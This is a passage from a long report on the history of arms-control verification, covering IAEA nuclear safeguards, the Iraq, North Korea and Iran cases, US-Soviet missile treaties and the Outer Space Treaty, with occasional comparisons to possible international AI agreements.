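The operator then keeps accounts. It divides the plant into areas, records all material that enters or leaves each one, and measures what is there about once a year. The opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and the closing stock, gives the "material unaccounted for". This is almost never zero, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes. The IAEA's statisticians have to decide whether the gap is too large to be error.

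At a large plant, measurement error can be large enough to hide the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. Its records could be wrong by 80 kg without any theft, and 80 kg is enough for about ten weapons. Inspectors at such plants need more frequent measurements and cannot rely on records alone.

Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. A broken seal shows that somebody has opened a container, and a camera above a spent fuel pool records any movement. Together they preserve what the agency calls continuity of knowledge, so inspectors do not have to measure everything again at each visit. If they lose that continuity, they have to re-establish what material is there.

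During a visit, inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count fuel assemblies, weigh cylinders, take radiation readings and send some samples to a laboratory. Since the 1990s they have also wiped surfaces with cotton cloths to collect environmental samples. Enrichment and reprocessing release microscopic particles, and a single uranium particle can show how highly enriched the material is. In 2003, samples from Iran contained highly enriched uranium, although Iran said it had made none. Much of it turned out to have arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan, so inspectors have to investigate where the material in a positive sample came from before concluding that the state produced it.

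The IAEA uses two measures to set its inspection effort. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The detection goal is how quickly inspectors should notice that this much is missing, based on how long a state would need to turn it into weapon parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
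|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

These are planning goals, and a skilled designer could build a bomb with less material. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. Safeguards are meant to give other governments early warning of diversion, and to deter a state that expects those governments to act on the warning. They do not physically prevent diversion.

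### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and the inspectors who visited its declared sites about twice a year found its nuclear material accounts in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN and IAEA teams with much wider powers discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it at Tuwaitha, a complex the regular inspectors had been visiting. Iraq had been enriching uranium with electromagnets, a method from the Manhattan Project that most experts considered obsolete. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it had also started a crash effort to make a bomb from its inspected reactor fuel, hoping to finish before anyone noticed.

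The old system checked whether a state's declaration was correct but did little to check whether it was complete. Under a basic safeguards agreement, Robichaud explains, the state itself declares which sites and materials inspectors will see.

The main fix was the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997. A state that adopts it must also report on uranium mines, fuel research and the manufacture of key equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site, and can take environmental samples there. The protocol is voluntary, and by 2023 it was in force in 140 states. The countries that most worry inspectors also have the most reason to refuse it, though inspectors can learn something from a refusal.

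### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept safeguards until 1992. It declared that it had separated a tiny amount of plutonium on one occasion, but inspectors' samples pointed to several rounds of reprocessing over several years. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites, after its board had seen American satellite photographs of them. The next month North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

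North Korea suspended its decision to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) a day before it took effect, and in 1994 agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

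Inspection worked in North Korea. The IAEA caught a false declaration within months, and other governments had more than a decade of warning before the test. They never found a penalty or reward large enough to persuade North Korea to stop, and war would have exposed Seoul to artillery fire. The treaty's withdrawal clause added to the problem by letting a state use its membership to acquire reactors and expertise, and then leave. The Security Council did not impose broad sanctions until after the test.

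### Iran since 2025

Iran, which has stayed in the treaty, is the current test of inspection. A 2015 agreement gave the IAEA unusually close access in return for relief from sanctions. After the United States abandoned the deal in 2018, Iran reduced the inspectors' access in stages and began enriching uranium to 60%, a level that needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as admitting in November that it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear sites.

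*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors have not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. The only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The IAEA last estimated Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kg, as of the day the bombing started. *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the agency cannot establish the stock's present size, composition or location. At 60% enrichment, 440.9 kg would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect any diversion of such material within a month, but by November 2026 inspectors had not seen it for 17 months.

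The two sides blame each other. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), and the United States, Britain, France and Germany say that no technical obstacle remains. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replies that holding Iran responsible confuses cause and effect and blames the victim of an attack, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. The agency has lowered its demands a little. In its November report, it asked Iran for "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

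Najafi's argument is self-serving, since Iran had hidden nuclear work long before anyone bombed it, but it resembles the Soviet objection of 1946. A government that expects more air strikes has a reason to hide its uranium even if it has no plan to build a bomb, because an enemy could use an inspector's report to choose targets. Military force can destroy plants that inspectors have found, but it can also make the next ones harder to find.

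The NPT's members also review the treaty at conferences, normally every five years. The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document, and the next was due in New York in April and May 2026, about two months after the second war began. These conferences cannot punish violators. The IAEA's board can report a breach to the Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto a penalty there, much as Baruch feared.

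### Why did the bomb spread so slowly?

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. About two dozen others keep some of the means to build them. After India's test in 1974, the CIA listed ten more countries that might follow, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did, and South Africa later dismantled its six bombs. Robichaud attributes this limited spread to security guarantees, international controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and a norm against acquiring the bomb. He thinks the norm may have mattered most.

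The NPT's early membership is evidence against giving the treaty most of the credit. France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all stayed out at first, and Robichaud compares the treaty in that period to a white picket fence. Its good record among members is partly due to selection, because states that did not want a bomb had little reason to refuse to sign.

South Korea shows how much influence alliances could have on nuclear programmes. It began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing troops. It ratified the NPT in 1975 but continued the programme. Washington then warned that the whole alliance was at risk and pressed France not to sell South Korea a reprocessing plant, and the programme gradually declined. The Soviet Union controlled its own allies more bluntly.

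Alliances could not restrain countries without a patron, such as India, which belonged to neither bloc. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporters responded with a "trigger list" of goods that they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. These controls made a bomb slower and more expensive to build, although a Pakistani smuggling network later evaded them. They also depended on the treaty system, because the NPT already required safeguards on nuclear exports, and without inspectors a buyer's promise of peaceful use would have been as hard to check as India's.

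Argentina and Brazil do not fit neatly into any of these explanations. They were rivals with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes, and neither belonged to the NPT. In 1991, after both had returned to civilian rule, they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's plants because each wanted to reassure the other. They joined the treaty later in the decade.

Outsiders usually stopped the members that cheated. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and war ended Iraq's later programme. Libya gave up its programme after years of sanctions and secret talks with Britain and the United States. Safeguards still hindered these states, because a government that has to hide its plants builds more slowly and takes more risks to buy parts. Rosenthal and Stern suggest that the explanation may differ from one country to the next, and nobody can divide the credit precisely between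 safeguards and outside action.

Pressure and protection from the superpowers were probably the main reasons states first accepted limits on their nuclear programmes. The treaty then made those limits easier to check and harder to reverse, and gave governments a common rule to enforce, including against states that neither superpower controlled. This reliance on the superpowers would leave the system vulnerable if they stopped cooperating. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that competition among the United States, Russia and China is already eroding the cooperation that supported the treaty. Allies that stopped trusting American protection would have the technical means to build nuclear weapons, and could leave the treaty with only three months' notice.

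## What limited the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals?

From 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals, which the NPT had not limited, through treaties with each other. Each government checked the other's compliance itself. A treaty on long-range nuclear weapons can count warheads, the missiles and bombers that carry them, or the launchers that fire the missiles, such as silos and submarine tubes. Negotiators at first counted launchers because those were what the other side could see.

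### Counting silos from space

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972, after the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The United States could have 1,054 on land and up to 710 in submarines, while the Soviet Union could have about 1,600 on land and up to 950 in submarines. The Americans accepted the smaller numbers partly because the agreement did not limit bombers or warheads, and they had more of both. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The limit was later reduced to one site.

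Both agreements allowed each country to check compliance only by national technical means, which were its own satellites and sensors. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the Soviet Union had rejected inspections because it feared espionage. Both countries promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide things from them. This worked well for large objects. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, admitted it in 1989 and then took the radar down.

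SALT I did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not detect under the nose cone. Engineers had learned to fit one missile with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). The United States put 550 Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, into silos built for single-warhead missiles, which added 1,100 warheads without adding a launcher. It also fitted 496 submarine tubes with Poseidon missiles that carried about ten warheads each. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in the mid-1970s, and its largest missile, the SS-18, could carry ten warheads. American long-range warheads rose from roughly 4,000 in 1970 to 10,000 in 1980, and Soviet ones from about 2,000 to more than 6,000.

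SALT I is the clearest case of the substitution problem, in which limiting one quantity shifts effort to another. Its Interim Agreement barred new missile silos but did not limit the number of warheads, so both countries could still add warheads by fitting several to each missile (MIRVs). The agreement did not cause the switch to MIRVs, because the United States had already tested them in 1968 and deployed them from 1970, largely to overwhelm the missile defences that the ABM Treaty later restricted.

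Negotiators discussed a ban on MIRVs in 1970. The American proposal would have banned testing, which only the United States had already done, and required inspections that Moscow was sure to refuse. The Soviet proposal would have banned production but allowed testing, so that Soviet engineers could catch up. Neither government pushed hard for a compromise.

Putting several independently targeted warheads on each missile (MIRVs) was more dangerous than simply adding warheads, because it gave both countries more to gain from striking first. If an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo, a missile with ten warheads can destroy five silos. It is also a tempting target, because destroying it eliminates all ten warheads. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side in the negotiations, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of MIRVs.

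SALT II, signed in 1979, tried to close the gap with a counting rule. If a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them, so the other side only had to watch the tests. The US Senate never approved the treaty, though both governments roughly followed it until 1986. The treaty also left out missiles with ranges below 5,500 km. By 1979 the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, which had three warheads and a range of about 5,000 km, enough to reach all of western Europe.

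The ABM Treaty was more successful, in that neither country built a nationwide missile defence in the 30 years it lasted, although the United States had planned a dozen sites. But the two countries may not have given up much, because the interceptors were expensive and probably would not have stopped a large attack. The United States shut its one permitted site in 1976, months after it opened.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

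NATO answered the SS-20 by deploying American missiles in western Europe from 1983. In 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

The ban made compliance easier to check in two ways. It applied to conventional as well as nuclear missiles, so inspectors did not have to establish what kind of warhead a missile carried. And because the permitted number was zero, a single missile found after the deadline would prove a violation.

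Harahan (1993), in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the US government's official history, describes five kinds of inspection:

- **Baseline.** Each government declared where its missiles were and how many it had. From July 1988, teams of ten had 60 days to visit the declared sites, 130 on the Soviet side and 31 on the American, and 24 hours at each to confirm the count.
- **Elimination.** Inspectors watched the destruction of the missiles and their launchers, which took three years.
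- **Closeout.** After a base or depot stopped handling the banned missiles, a team confirmed that it had.
- **Short notice.** Each side could check current or former sites for returning missiles 20 times a year for three years, then 15 times a year for five years and ten times a year for another five.
- **Portal monitoring.** Up to 30 inspectors could live outside one factory in the other country and watch its gates around the clock for as long as 13 years.

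Portal monitoring was introduced because two missiles assembled at the Votkinsk plant, in a closed city about 1,000 km from Moscow, were hard to tell apart. The plant had assembled the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and the Soviet Union wanted to keep assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railway cars. Their second stages differed in length by only 20 cm, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

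The Americans could not enter the plant. They could weigh and measure every railway car large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, and scan the missile through its canister. Eight times a year they could choose a canister and have it opened, which could expose a hidden SS-20. Soviet inspectors had a matching post in Magna, Utah, outside a plant that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

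Inspectors could also confuse the two missiles at bases, where the canisters stayed closed, so they used a neutron detector to distinguish the SS-20, which carried three warheads, from the SS-25, which carried one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites the detector as an example of verification that required new tools. American teams eventually carried out 452 inspections, in addition to the permanent watch at Votkinsk, and escorted 270 foreign teams around American sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

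The treaty still let both countries substitute other weapons. Similar missiles remained legal on ships and aircraft, and neither country had to destroy the warheads it removed from the banned missiles. The United States rebuilt its Pershing II warheads as bombs. But of all these treaties, INF is the most likely to have changed the arms race. Both countries had recently spent heavily on the missiles, and the Soviet Union gave up 654 SS-20s that it would have had little reason to scrap unilaterally.

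### START and New START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, returned to long-range weapons and this time required cuts. Each side could keep 1,600 missiles and bombers, with 6,000 warheads. START set how many warheads each type of missile counted as carrying, as SALT II had in effect done, but inspectors could now check that a missile did not carry more.

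Each government told the other where its missiles were and reported changes. Some missiles carried a unique identifier, so if inspectors at one base found a missile that the records placed at another, they had evidence of a false declaration. The treaty also required each country to let the other receive the data its missiles broadcast in test flights. Baker notes that it allowed only 11 exceptions a year for encrypting this data or storing it in capsules.

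START II, signed in 1993, would have corrected the main omission of SALT I by banning MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never took effect. The next treaty, in 2002, promised cuts to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads but had no verification of its own. Baker quotes the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis, who called it "domestic political theater". American intelligence agencies said they could not confidently check Russian compliance once START expired, but thought Russia would probably comply because its arsenal was so expensive to maintain.

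New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The two governments exchanged full data twice a year, gave every missile and bomber an identifier, and notified each other when they moved one. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year. The negotiators dropped permanent monitoring at factories, which had reportedly cost a lot and added little.

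Inspectors now counted actual warheads. At a missile base, the hosts said how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts opened it to show the warheads under soft covers, which hid their design but not their number. Even a small sample can deter cheating. Suppose a fifth of the missiles at a country's bases secretly carried extra warheads. Inspecting one missile at random would expose this only 20% of the time, but ten such inspections would expose it about 89% of the time.

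New START also had gaps. A bomber counted as one warhead even if it could carry 16 or more. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage or short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia had many more than the United States. Russia worked on a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, which did not fit the treaty's categories.

Baker finds no known major failure to detect cheating under INF, START and New START. Over the life of the three treaties, one government accused the other of a serious secret violation only once. But neither side is widely thought to have tried the worst kind of cheating, keeping far more long-range weapons than a treaty allowed. This may be because inspection deterred them, or because neither wanted to.

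### Did the treaties cause the cuts?

The American totals below come from declassified records, while the Soviet and Russian totals are outside estimates, which vary widely for the 1980s and 1990s. Both exclude retired warheads that had not yet been dismantled.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | Agreements in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 26,000 | 12,000 | None on arsenals |
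| 1980 | 24,000 | 30,000 | ABM; SALT limits, informally |
| 1986 | 23,000 | 40,000–45,000 | ABM |
| 1991 | 19,000 | 29,000–35,000 | ABM, INF |
| 2000 | 10,600 | 12,000–21,000 | ABM, INF, START |
| 2015 | 4,600 | 4,500 | INF, New START |
| 2025 | 3,700 | 4,300 | New START, suspended by Russia |

These treaties limited missiles, launchers and deployed long-range warheads, not the totals in the table, and none required either country to dismantle a warhead. The two countries' combined stockpile grew by more than 60% between 1970 and 1986, while SALT was the main limit on offensive weapons. But the American stockpile had peaked at about 31,000 in 1967 and was already falling before the first treaty, as the armed forces retired old short-range weapons.

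The timing of the steepest American cuts also suggests that the treaties were not their main cause. The stockpile fell from about 19,000 warheads in 1991 to 11,000 in 1994, and START took effect only in December 1994. Much of the drop came from President George H. W. Bush's promise in September 1991 to withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons. Gorbachev made a similar promise a week later. Neither promise was legally binding or provided for inspection. The stockpile then halved between 2000 and 2010, mostly because President George W. Bush decided that the country needed fewer warheads.

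The end of the Cold War was therefore the main cause of the fall. The treaties did more to make the cuts hard to reverse than to cause them, because rebuilding a demolished silo takes longer than abandoning a promise. START also gave Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus a legal route to giving up the Soviet weapons left on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up. INF came before the Cold War ended, so it cannot merely have formalized cuts that the end of the war had caused.

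Inspections probably helped because generals who knew how many missiles the other side had did not need to plan for the highest number it might have. The missile gap of the 1950s had shown that guessing at that number could be expensive. Stockpile totals do not show this benefit of inspections.

### How the treaties ended

The ABM Treaty was the first to end. In December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave, because it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran. Nobody had accused Russia of a new violation. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia declared that START II no longer bound it, and so kept its land-based MIRVs. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new weapons, including the torpedo and the cruise missile, as Russia's response to American missile defence.

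The INF Treaty ended over an alleged violation. The United States raised concerns with Russia from at least 2013, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear security organisation, and in 2014 publicly accused it of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles. The United States formally withdrew in August 2019 and tested its own ground-launched cruise missile about two weeks later. American officials had also complained that China, which the treaty did not bind, was building large numbers of such missiles.

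The INF Treaty's inspection rights lasted 13 years and expired in 2001, so American intelligence had to detect the Russian missile without inspections. Baker tentatively concludes that it did this adequately. The treaty still ended, because Washington could not persuade Moscow to give up the missile and some American officials were happy to withdraw.

New START broke down more slowly. Both sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2021 they extended the treaty by five years, the most it allowed. After invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspectors return. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation but said it would respect the treaty's numerical limits. Russia stopped sharing data, and the United States then did the same. By 2024 the US State Department could say only that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit and might have exceeded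 it slightly.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its main limits while the two countries worked out a new agreement, but Trump refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After the six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) quoted a source as saying there was no dialogue.

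In September a Kremlin spokesman said that talks were "long overdue", according to The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, and Putin said that their declaration would not force countries to comply, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported.

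China's involvement makes a successor treaty harder to design. China has roughly 600 warheads, far fewer than the United States or Russia, and has long said that both must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi did not repeat this condition at Shenzhen. But Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China halted its build-up. He called such a cut "a hard thing".

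### Did verification take decades to build?

The nuclear record is already part of the argument over an AI pause. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) cites the INF Treaty as proof that states can verify limits on complex technology, but warns that such regimes "took decades to build both the infrastructure and the trust" and that AI does not allow that much time. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) lists this shortage of time among the main obstacles to controlling AI.

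Harahan notes that the United States had been proposing on-site inspections to the Soviet Union for more than 30 years before the INF Treaty. The Soviets refused for most of that time. Once inspections were agreed, the United States had less than six months to set up an agency to carry them out. Reagan ordered its creation on 15 January 1988, and it had to be ready for inspections by 1 July. It had a director on 1 February and about 40 staff a week later. Planners expected it to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

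The agency could move so fast because the work was mostly simple. Baker describes inspectors counting missiles and measuring their length, which they could have done in 1958. The more advanced equipment took longer. The scanner at Votkinsk came into use only in 1990, but until then the inspectors had other ways to check railway cars.

Some parts of nuclear verification took a long time to develop. The United States recovered its first photographs from spy satellites in 1960, 12 years before SALT I. Building the worldwide network of 300 stations that monitors for nuclear tests has taken more than two decades. No treaty has yet included a way to confirm that a country has dismantled a warhead, partly because measurements good enough to prove that an object is a warhead could also reveal its design.

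Practice also mattered. Baker finds that every strong system of nuclear verification followed a weaker one. Before INF, a 1986 agreement among 35 countries let small teams observe large military exercises, and they made only five inspections in its first year. The two superpowers then accepted inspection of intermediate-range missiles, and later of long-range ones. This sequence is the best evidence for Anthropic's point about trust, but it took only about eight years, from the 1986 agreement to START's entry into force.

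The delay before 1986 was political, and better equipment would probably not have shortened it much. Soviet leaders refused inspection until Gorbachev, who wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, reversed the policy within about two years of taking power. The United States had demanded the right to inspect any suspicious site at any time, but it dropped the demand in 1987, when it became clear that Moscow might agree and that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in American weapons plants.

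## Did treaties moderate the space race?

No agreement slowed the race to the Moon, but while it was under way, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for conduct in space, including a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, the same year diplomats wrote most of those rules into a treaty.

### Kennedy's offer of a joint landing

President Kennedy wanted to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, but he also offered several times to work with the Soviets. In his January 1961 inaugural address, he asked them to cooperate in space. Ten days later he proposed joint work on weather forecasting, communications satellites and probes to Mars and Venus, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025). That June, in Vienna, he suggested to Nikita Khrushchev that the two countries go to the Moon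 together. Khrushchev replied that disarmament had to come first.

On 20 September 1963 Kennedy made the offer in public, asking the UN General Assembly why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition". Issues in Science and Technology's *John F. Kennedy's Space Legacy and Its Lessons for Today* argues that he was serious, because tension had eased since the Cuban missile crisis and Apollo's cost worried him. Moscow had shown some interest. The Space Review reports that earlier that month the Soviet scientist Anatoly Blagonravov had written to NASA that talks on a joint crewed landing should begin once both countries had landed instruments on the Moon.

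The Soviet government never formally accepted Kennedy's proposal for a joint moon landing, and Congress barred NASA from spending money on one without congressional consent. On 12 November 1963 Kennedy ordered proposals for cooperation, but he was assassinated ten days later. NASA sent its report to President Johnson in January 1964 and reminded him that space technology was partly interchangeable with military technology. Interest in a joint landing then faded.

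The joint mission Kennedy proposed would have required showing a rival rockets that were closely related to missiles. The Soviet Union would also have had to reveal how little it had done, since its leaders did not approve a crewed landing programme until August 1964, after Kennedy had made his offer.

William Tubman, the president of Liberia, called for a moratorium of up to ten years on space exploration, but neither superpower stopped. He argued that human knowledge kept advancing faster than human understanding, and that poor countries would also suffer from the great powers' mistakes (Buono, 2025, *A Celestial Magna Carta*).

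### How a resolution became a treaty

An American test called Starfish Prime did much to bring about the ban on nuclear weapons in space. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 km above the Pacific. The explosion damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit, according to *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025). Kennedy worried that further tests could make it too dangerous to send astronauts to the Moon.

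Inspection was the main obstacle to a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. President Eisenhower had insisted on inspection in 1960, and a committee of Kennedy's officials unanimously opposed a ban in 1962. They doubted that any available instrument could find a small warhead in orbit, and they feared that foreign inspectors would learn about America's secret spy satellites. Kennedy asked whether the United States had to demand inspection on every subject. He decided to settle for a declaration, with each country using its own intelligence to check compliance.

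The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that banning orbital weapons without inspection would set a bad precedent and let the Soviet Union develop them in secret, according to *The Cosmic Bomb* (Buono, 2025). The Soviet Union at first rejected a ban unless the United States also gave up its foreign bases. In September 1963 the American official Raymond Garthoff privately told a Soviet diplomat that the United States would not insist on inspection, and Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko soon offered a ban. By then the Soviet Union had stopped objecting to American spy satellites, partly because its own had become useful.

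On 17 October 1963 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884, which called on states not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. A second resolution, in December, set out wider principles, including that no state could claim territory in space. The Soviet Union had wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to protect companies planning communications satellites. According to Inside Science, they compromised by allowing companies to operate in space if governments made sure that the companies followed international agreements.

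These resolutions were not legally binding, and by 1966 a Moon landing was close enough to make a treaty urgent. The two countries submitted drafts on 16 June. The American negotiator, Arthur Goldberg, later recalled that they already agreed on 80% of the content, since much of it came from the resolutions and the 1959 Antarctic Treaty.

Two disputes held up the rest of the treaty. The Americans wanted access at all times to any station on the Moon, but the Soviets would accept only reciprocal visits. The Soviets wanted any country that hosted a satellite-tracking station for one party to offer the same to every other party. The Americans eventually accepted reciprocal visits with advance notice, and the Soviets dropped their demand about tracking stations. The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967, the US Senate approved it by 88 votes to none, and it took effect that October.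 More than 110 states have joined.

### What the treaty requires

| Article | Rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **II** | No state may claim any part of space, the Moon or another celestial body | Whether companies may own the minerals they extract |
| **IV** | No weapons of mass destruction in orbit or elsewhere in space; no military bases or weapons tests on celestial bodies | Conventional weapons in orbit, most anti-satellite weapons, and missiles that pass through space |
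| **VI** | States are responsible for what their companies do in space, and must authorise and supervise it | How strict the supervision must be |
| **XII** | Parties may visit one another's stations and vehicles on the Moon, with notice and on a basis of reciprocity | Satellites and anything else in orbit |
| **XVI** | A party may leave with one year's notice | What counts as a good reason, since it need not give one |

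Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty is unusual because international law does not normally hold a state responsible for everything its private firms do. The American government must license and supervise a company such as SpaceX, and other governments can complain to Washington instead of the company. A similar rule for AI would make the American and Chinese governments answerable for their developers.

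Article XII gives parties a right to inspect the Moon, where nobody has a base, but not satellites, which might carry a bomb. The United States had planned a spacecraft that could fly up to Soviet satellites, possibly carrying a detector for nuclear material, but cancelled it before any test flight. At the Senate hearings, Cyrus Vance, a senior official, conceded that the Soviet Union could secretly orbit a few nuclear weapons. He argued that so few would not threaten the United States, and that the country would notice a larger number.

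### The missile that did not complete an orbit

Two days before its ambassador signed the treaty, the Soviet Union carried out its first fully successful test of a fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS). An ordinary long-range missile follows an arc that peaks at about 1,000 to 1,900 km. FOBS would instead enter a low orbit at about 200 km and fire a rocket to drop out of it before completing a full orbit. It could therefore reach the United States from the south, while the main American warning radars faced north.

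In November 1967, McNamara told the American public about the Soviet missile tests and said they did not violate the Outer Space Treaty, because the missile would not complete an orbit (*News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, 1967). Some officials at NASA and the State Department disagreed. But the test missiles carried no nuclear warheads, so the tests would have been legal even if the treaty covered partial orbits. The Soviet Union could keep the missile in a silo and break the treaty, if at all, only once a nuclear war had begun.

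The Soviet Union deployed FOBS in 1968, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War*. The Johnson administration had reasons not to object strongly. It thought FOBS less accurate and less destructive than an ordinary missile, and it did not want to damage a new treaty with an accusation it could not prove. SALT II would have closed the loophole by explicitly banning fractional orbital missiles, but it never took effect. The Soviet Union had retired its own by 1983. In 2021 China reportedly tested a similar system carrying a hypersonic glider, though it described the flight as a routine test of a reusable spacecraft.

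### Cooperation on debris, radio and docking

The treaty's parties later added detail where it was vague. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches an object must pay for any damage it does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault, but must pay for damage in orbit only if the state was at fault. A Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. The Registration Convention, which the General Assembly adopted in 1974, requires states to report their satellites' orbits and general function to the UN, but governments often describe military satellites in only a few bland words.

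The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, coordinates satellite frequencies and orbits. A government tells the ITU which frequencies and orbit a satellite will use, then negotiates with any country whose satellites the new one might disrupt. Earlier filings generally have priority, although the ITU reserves some positions for countries without satellites. The ITU has little power to punish violations, but states mostly comply because satellites on the same frequency can jam each other, so an operator that ignores the rules risks losing its own signal. An AI developer that breaks a safety rule faces no such immediate penalty.

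Disputes over orbits continue. Some equatorial countries have claimed parts of the orbit about 36,000 km up, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. Colombia repeated its claim in 2024, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon*. Companies have also reserved orbits for large satellite fleets they might never launch, and in 2019 the ITU began requiring them to launch in stages or lose part of their reservations.

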